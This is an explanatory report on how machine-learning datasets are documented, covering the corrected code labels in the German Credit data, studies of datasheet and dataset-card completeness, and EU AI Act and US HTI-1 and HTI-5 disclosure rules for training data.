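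Some adaptations have fewer questions about cleaning. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a template for translation data, omits them all because the person filling it in probably did not create the dataset and would not know the answers. This is realistic, but it means that any cleaning step the creator never recorded will stay unrecorded.

### The wrong labels in German Credit

German Credit is one of the three datasets that fairness researchers use most, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), and its documentation was badly wrong for 25 years. It contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank, granted between 1973 and 1975. Walter Häußler used the records in his doctoral thesis in the late 1970s, and they later became part of a European project that compared algorithms. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at the University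 of California, Irvine, released them in November 1994.

Most columns contain codes, so a reader needs a separate list of what the codes mean. In 2019 Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, used German-language sources to correct the list. Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, report that 11 of the 20 input variables needed correcting. The table gives the codes for a borrower's checking account and the share of loans with each code that went bad in Szepannek and Lübke's 700 training records. These shares are high because whoever prepared the data oversampled bad loans, which make up 30% of the dataset but were about 5% of the bank's loans.

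| Code | Old label | Correct label | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overdrawn | No checking account | 45.2% |
| 2 | 0 to 199 marks | Overdrawn | 39.7% |
| 3 | At least 200 marks, or salary paid in for a year | 0 to 199 marks | 20.5% |
| 4 | No checking account | At least 200 marks, or salary paid in for a year | 10.5% |

The safest borrowers in the German Credit data were the people with the most money in their checking accounts, but the old labels described them as having no checking account. The old list put "no checking account" last when it belonged first, which shifted every other label by one. The savings codes have the same error, and both incorrect lists appear in SAS's *Variable Layout for SAMPSIO.DMAGECR (German Credit Data Set)*, which describes the company's own copy of the data. The regular shift suggests that someone matched the codes to a list in a different order rather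 than mistyping a few entries, but it doesn't show who did this or when.

The old code list also mislabelled credit history. Among borrowers it described as having repaid their loans properly, 60% of loans went bad, compared with 16% among those it described as having a "critical account" or debts elsewhere. The correct labels are almost the reverse. The old list classed 96.3% of borrowers as foreign workers, when the true figure is 3.7%.

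Four more columns looked like ordinary numbers but were codes for ranges. One supposedly gave the loan instalment as a percentage of disposable income, with values from 1 to 4. A 1 means at least 35% and a 4 means less than 20%, so a higher code means the instalment takes a smaller share of income.

Anyone who calculated these rates could have become suspicious, but plausible rates are not a reliable sign that the labels are correct. In the column for a borrower's most valuable property, the old labels gave real estate owners the lowest rate of bad loans, 21%, which seems sensible. Under the correct labels, 21% is the rate for people with no known property, and the rate for real estate owners is 46%. Szepannek and Lübke could think of no business reason for this pattern, so they removed the column.

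### Women counted as men

The error that matters most for fairness research affects a column that combines sex and marital status. The old list gave each code to one sex only. In the corrected list, one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the borrower's sex from that code. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the page for the corrected release, states this.

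*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) treats sex as the protected attribute and counts 690 men and 310 women. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* gives the corrected distribution, in which 31.0% of borrowers have the mixed code and 9.2% are single women. The 310 "women" appear to be everyone with the mixed code, which includes an unknown number of single men. The 92 single women, the only borrowers the codes clearly identify as female, are among the 690 "men". A gap in approval rates between these two groups is therefore very weak evidence of how a model treats women.

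Researchers kept using the old labels after the correction. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) still describes gender as an attribute of the dataset. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tests ways to tell rejected applicants what they could change. Its version of the data has columns for "male" and "single", but neither can be derived from the corrected codes. Another column records whether the applicant has a checking account. If that column also came from the old list, the applicants marked as having no account are actually those with the healthiest accounts.

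The old release is still available from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, but its page, *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, does not mention the correction, so a researcher who finds that page first has no reason to look for another.

Mistakes in the names given to codes do not affect most published accuracy figures, because a model receives the same codes whatever they are called. The mistakes matter when people interpret the model, explain a decision or compare groups, and many researchers now use the data for those purposes.

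*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes a datasheet written about 45 years after the loans. It establishes that someone discarded some records, grouped several variables into ranges and combined sex with marital status, and that "bad" covers everything from a late payment to a default. It is not known whether the raw data survive or what formula was used to transform the loan amounts. The datasheet also does not give the number of records that the bank or Häußler discarded, or the reason. A datasheet written at the time could have included these missing details, though it could also have contained the wrong codes.

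### What publishers of datasets write down

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first presented in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories. They recorded whether each dataset's download page included particular kinds of information, most of them based on Gebru and colleagues' questions.

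| Information on the page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| Description of the records | 92% |
| How the creators sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| Other ways they could have done so | 2% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| A list of corrections | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues did not count descriptions in academic papers, where some creators may have explained their cleaning instead. But papers do not always make the cleaning clear, as Simson and colleagues found when they tried to reconstruct how fairness studies had handled race in the COMPAS data.

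What gets documented depends heavily on what the repository asks for. In two of the repositories, almost all datasets linked to papers that used them. None did in the other two, because those repositories had no place for such links.

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, studied the 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty documentation page, called a dataset card, but these datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% of cards had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads.

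Even in popular dataset cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. The recommended template, as Yang and colleagues reproduce it, has headings for the source of the data and for annotation but none for cleaning or removed records, so a creator could complete every section without mentioning an exclusion rule.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) looked more closely at 321 Hugging Face cards and found that ten of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of them. These counts are all from 2023 or earlier, when the number of datasets on the site was doubling every 18 weeks, so the shares may be quite different now.

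### Documentation inside firms

Public repositories reveal little about the hospital, loan and delivery records that firms use for domain models. Evidence from inside firms comes mostly from interviews. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, in which documentation emerged as one of the biggest challenges of deploying machine learning.

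For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet proposal. The practitioners' existing documentation was mostly ad hoc, and they wanted it built into the tools they already used and automated where possible. They often did not see how the questions related to possible harm to people.

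Gebru and colleagues had found something similar when they tried their questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers moved them into other sections, such as those on collection and composition. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. By January 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun internal trials of datasheets. None of this shows how many firms now keep datasheets, or how good those datasheets are.

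### Whether datasheets change what developers notice

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave machine learning engineers a problem to solve with unfamiliar facial recognition data and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet. Those engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than the others, and relied heavily on the datasheet when working out what a problem involved.

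This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about what the engineers noticed. It doesn't establish that they would have built a better model or spotted a harmful exclusion rule, which is less conspicuous than a privacy problem in a collection of faces. Talking aloud to a researcher may also make people more thoughtful than they are at work. And the engineers were reading about data that someone else had prepared, while the proposal also aims to make creators reconsider their own choices as they fill in the answers. Testing this would require giving some teams a datasheet before they start cleaning, then comparing their rules with those of teams without one.

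### Cost, confidentiality and box-ticking

Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet always takes time to write, but argue that it saves creators from answering the same questions repeatedly. They add that teams will write one only if it fits into their normal work. The time is hardest to justify for data that change constantly, such as a delivery company's daily trips. Automatic counts would help there, but Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the whole process because much of its purpose is to make creators think about their data. To meet both needs, software could record how many records each rule deleted, and a person could be required to explain the rule whenever that number changes sharply.

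Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, since a datasheet can reveal trade secrets or create legal risks, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge. A lender that published its exclusion rules might also help applicants game its model. A firm could still keep a datasheet for its own staff, which would be enough to warn the planner who wants to use the cleaned trips to decide on spare vans. It would not help patients, borrowers or outside researchers unless the firm shared it, by choice or because the law required it.

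Some evidence supports the complaint that people will treat datasheets as a formality. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, but the question about cleaning still begins "Was any", and creators who answer no may skip the rest of that group of questions. *Reasoning-OCR* (2025) presents a set of images for testing AI models. In its datasheet, the creators say that they selected images suited to their questions, but not how many they rejected or what those were like. They answered "No" when asked whether they had saved the raw data, and named a text editor as their labelling software. They also answered "No" when asked what other tasks the dataset could serve.

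A short datasheet answer is sometimes right. *Concept* (2024), a test of systems that recommend products in conversation, reports no cleaning or labelling in its datasheet because its creators released the raw data. Readers can learn even from the thin answers in *Reasoning-OCR* that nobody can recover the rejected images.

Asking for numbers would make empty answers harder to write. A dataset's creator can write "removed outliers" without looking at them, but to write "10 of 1,000 trips, all breakdowns" they have to check the records or make something up. Rondina and colleagues measured only whether information was present, not whether it was correct. German Credit's incorrect list of codes would have passed that check for 25 years. Grömping could correct the list because other descriptions of the same data had survived in German.

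## Legal duties to disclose cleaning and labelling

Datasheets are voluntary, and a firm that writes one can keep it private. The European Union and the United States have both tried to legally require developers to document their models. Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require a technical file for every AI system it classes as high-risk. Since January 2025, US rules have required certified hospital software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026, about a year before the EU's begins.

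### What the AI Act requires developers to record

Article 10 of the Act covers the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. It applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage its data in a way that suits the system's purpose, which includes attending to:

- where the data came from
- preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation
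- assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
- biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights
- gaps in the data and how to address them

The item about assumptions is the most relevant to the problem with predicting medical bills, because it requires the provider to decide explicitly what the bills are meant to measure.

Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Deleting odd records is an easy way to reduce errors, but it makes the data less complete if the records describe real events. The standard depends on the system's purpose, so removing extreme blood pressure readings might be acceptable in a model for routine check-ups but not in one for emergency triage.

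The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical file. Point 2(d) covers the training data, including how the provider obtained and selected them, "labelling procedures" and "data cleaning methodologies (e.g. outliers detection)". It also mentions datasheets.

Like the datasheet's question about cleaning, point 2(d) does not explicitly require the number of deleted records or a description of them. The term "labelling procedures" fits people tagging images better than a developer choosing a column of billing data as the label, which involves no labelling by hand.

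Other parts of Annex IV fill some of these gaps. Point 2(b) requires the provider to state what the system is designed to optimise for and to explain the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. The documentation for a model that predicts cost should therefore name cost as the target and give a reason for choosing it. Point 3 requires the provider to report the system's accuracy for specific groups of people and its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and point 4 requires an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate. Point 6 covers relevant changes over the system's lifetime, so a later switch to a different label should be recorded.

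### Which systems the Act covers, and when

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. These are the categories most relevant to health care and credit:

| Type of system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Credit scores and checks on whether a person can repay, except for detecting fraud | 2 December 2027 |
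| Risk assessment and pricing for a person's life or health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for benefits and services, including health care | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates generally need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. A lender could therefore keep using an older credit model for years without preparing a file.

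The list leaves out many of the models described in earlier sections, including sales forecasts and credit scores for companies. It generally leaves out route planning too, although it covers software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour. The insurance item covers risk assessment and pricing, so it does not clearly apply to a tool like nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient's care should last.

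It is also unclear whether the Act would cover a model that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. The Act would apply if a public authority used the model to decide who was eligible for a service, or if the software counted as a medical device of the right class. A vendor supplying a private hospital might argue that a spending forecast has no medical purpose. Choosing cost as the label could then help the vendor avoid the Act's requirement to disclose that label.

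### Who can read the file

The technical file is not public. The provider must write it before putting the system on the market, keep it for ten years afterwards and give it to national regulators on request. Regulators can also demand access to the training, validation and test data. For banks, the financial supervisor will usually be the regulator. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation they need for their work. All these authorities must keep trade secrets confidential.

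Access to the training data may not help a regulator who wants to examine an exclusion rule, because that data no longer contains the deleted records. Article 10 does not explicitly require a provider to keep the raw data.

For a medical device, an independent assessor examines the system before it goes on sale. Credit-scoring providers assess their own systems, so nobody outside the company has to read the documentation unless a regulator asks for it. A bank that builds its own model is both the provider and the user.

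Hospitals and lenders that buy a system receive instructions for use, which must describe its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, give relevant information about the training data. Patients and borrowers do not receive these instructions. Someone affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role in it, but the explanation need not cover how the developer cleaned the data.

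### Turning Annex IV into forms and standards

Annex IV lists topics but provides no form. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, propose three templates, for data, models and applications. They developed these with feedback from engineers, lawyers, managers and product specialists at several companies. The data template is more specific than Annex IV, with places for target variables, cleaning, transformations, and intended and unintended uses.

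The templates follow the division of work inside a firm. Data teams record where the data came from and how they prepared it, model teams record training and performance, and application teams record the purpose and limitations. Each document refers to the others. This division saves people from writing about things they don't know, but a poor choice of label may be visible only to someone who reads the documents together. For example, the data form could accurately describe a column as "total medical cost" while the application form accurately gives the purpose as "find patients who need extra care".

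Lucaj and colleagues designed the data template so that a dataset's owner can complete it before knowing every model that will use the data. Model developers can later add their own projects to a section on known uses. Each finished version of a document should stay unchanged so that someone can reconstruct how the system stood at an earlier date. This would help a lender whose cleaning rules change each time it retrains its model.

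The three worked examples are a dataset of skin tones, a neural network that finds human silhouettes in photos, and a safety system for construction sites. None of them is a model trained on business records to predict a proxy, so they do not show whether the forms would lead a team to question its label.

European standards are meant to supply the missing technical detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally accepted for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting such standards, including one on dataset quality and governance and another on managing bias. They missed their original 2025 deadline, and the delay was a main argument for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025 they adopted measures intended to make the main standards available by the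 end of 2026.

Without a standard, each provider has to decide what terms such as "sufficiently representative" mean for its own data. Annex IV allows this but requires any provider that applies no harmonised standard to describe its own solutions in detail.

### The US source attributes

The US requirement applied to patient-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a voluntary certification programme for such software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

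ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to provide facts, called "source attributes", about the predictive tools they supplied. It defined these tools broadly, as technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition did not depend on a tool's risk or intended use. A cost forecast or a sepsis alert could therefore qualify if it came with the certified software, but a tool that an insurer ran on its own computers would not.

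The 31 attributes for predictive tools included several that bear on labels and exclusions:

- the value that the tool produces, and whether it is a prediction, a recommendation or another kind of output
- the tool's intended use and the patients it is for
- the criteria for including records in the training data or excluding them
- whether the inputs include characteristics such as race, sex, age or social circumstances
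- how well the training data represent patients with those characteristics
- how relevant the training data are to the places where staff will use the tool

The rest included the developer's approach to fairness, validation on outside data, measured performance, and plans for monitoring and updates. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to provide plain-language descriptions that users could see on screen or reach through a link.

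No attribute specifically required developers to disclose the outcome used as the training label. The developer of a sepsis model could describe its output as "the risk of sepsis" without mentioning that the labels came from billing codes. The exclusion attribute was more precise than Annex IV in requiring the exclusion criteria rather than a description of cleaning methods, but neither required a count of the excluded patients.

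### Why ONC removed the attributes

HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, published on 29 December 2025, proposed the HTI-5 rule, which would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. One revision would delete the source attributes for predictive tools, which officials also call AI model cards. Healthcare Dive reports that HHS justified the deletion by saying there was "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care, for example by getting hospitals to drop faulty models or test them on local data. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that HHS also cited the White House's policy of loosening AI rules.

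The requirement had been in force for less than a year at that point. Hospitals had had little time to drop a model because of what they read in its attributes, and any that did had no particular reason to say so publicly. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that the attributes were useless.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of the public comments on the attributes opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the attributes' main readers were the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor software, not bedside doctors. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that they were also meant to help organisations decide whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

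The final rule kept the deletion. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. Gayed's investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026) reports that ONC also thought the requirement affected relatively few developers.

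Software vendors welcomed the final rule, but the statement from their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), does not mention the attributes. HHS expects the rule to save developers $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 criteria and revises seven, and not the attributes alone.

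None of this establishes how much hospitals used the attributes. ONC's point about clinicians is plausible, since few would stop to read about training data during a shift, but it doesn't apply to the purchasing and safety teams that some commenters thought were the intended readers. Those commenters described who could use the information, not how many hospitals did. A survey asking the hospital committees that approve software whether an attribute had ever changed a decision would be more informative than either argument.

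HHS published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, except for three sections of amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027 (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*). Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the date for the attributes. From that date, developers will also no longer have to apply the programme's risk management practices to predictive tools. Pennic notes that certification audits will no longer cover how developers monitor a model whose performance drifts.

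Both safeguards that ONC pointed to have gaps. Nonalgorithmic observes that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to look for tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The model in the 2019 hospital study left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital should notice it. But a search based on inputs would not lead anyone to examine the label.

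### A cost-trained model under each set of rules

A developer can disclose the label without showing whether it was a good choice. The table shows what a developer would have had to disclose under the EU and US requirements about a model that predicts medical costs to find patients who need extra care, assuming both sets of requirements apply to the model.

| Information | AI Act technical file | US source attributes |
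|---|---|---|
| The model predicts cost | Yes, under what it is designed to optimise for | Probably, although "a risk score" might have been accepted |
| Why the developer chose cost | Yes, with the assumptions behind it | Not required |
| Which records the developer removed | Selection and cleaning methods | Inclusion and exclusion criteria |
| How many records it removed, and what they described | Not explicitly required | Not required |
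| Whether patients with equal scores are equally ill | Only if the developer's own checks for bias compare illness | Only if the developer chose to measure fairness by illness |
| Who receives the information | Regulators on request, and outside assessors for medical devices | Hospitals and their staff |

The developer could truthfully write that the model predicts next year's medical costs, that hospitals should use it to find patients with complex needs, and that its predictions are accurate for both Black and white patients. A careful reader might wonder whether cost was a good measure of need, but could not tell from the answers that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

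Disclosing the label alone would probably have achieved little, since the industry's use of cost was already known. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem by comparing the scores with patients' chronic conditions.

Each approach makes that comparison easier in a different way. The AI Act should produce a fuller explanation, including the reasons for choosing the label, but mainly for regulators, who would need to obtain patient records to test it. The US attributes contained less information, but they went to hospitals, which already had the diagnoses and laboratory results needed to check the scores. Hospitals also have the scores, so they could run that check without the attributes, but they are more likely to think of it if they know the scores are based on cost.

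In a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians' decisions provided a second measure to compare with the AI's, much as chronic conditions did in the hospital study. The figures don't explain why the AI turned down so many requests, and its training label may be unrelated to the refusals. They became public after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

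### Contracts after December 2026

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require them again with every model update. A contract could also correct the attributes' main weakness by requiring the vendor to disclose the exact outcome used in training, the number of records each exclusion rule removed, and a sample of those records for the hospital to examine.

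Large hospital systems may be able to insist on such terms, but small and rural hospitals have less bargaining power. ONC heard this argument about a different part of the same rule. Gayed reports that the agency had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after providers warned that they would have to check for these features themselves and that small hospitals would struggle to get them written into contracts. The argument applies at least as strongly to training data, because a hospital can usually test whether a security feature works but cannot see which patients a vendor deleted from the data.
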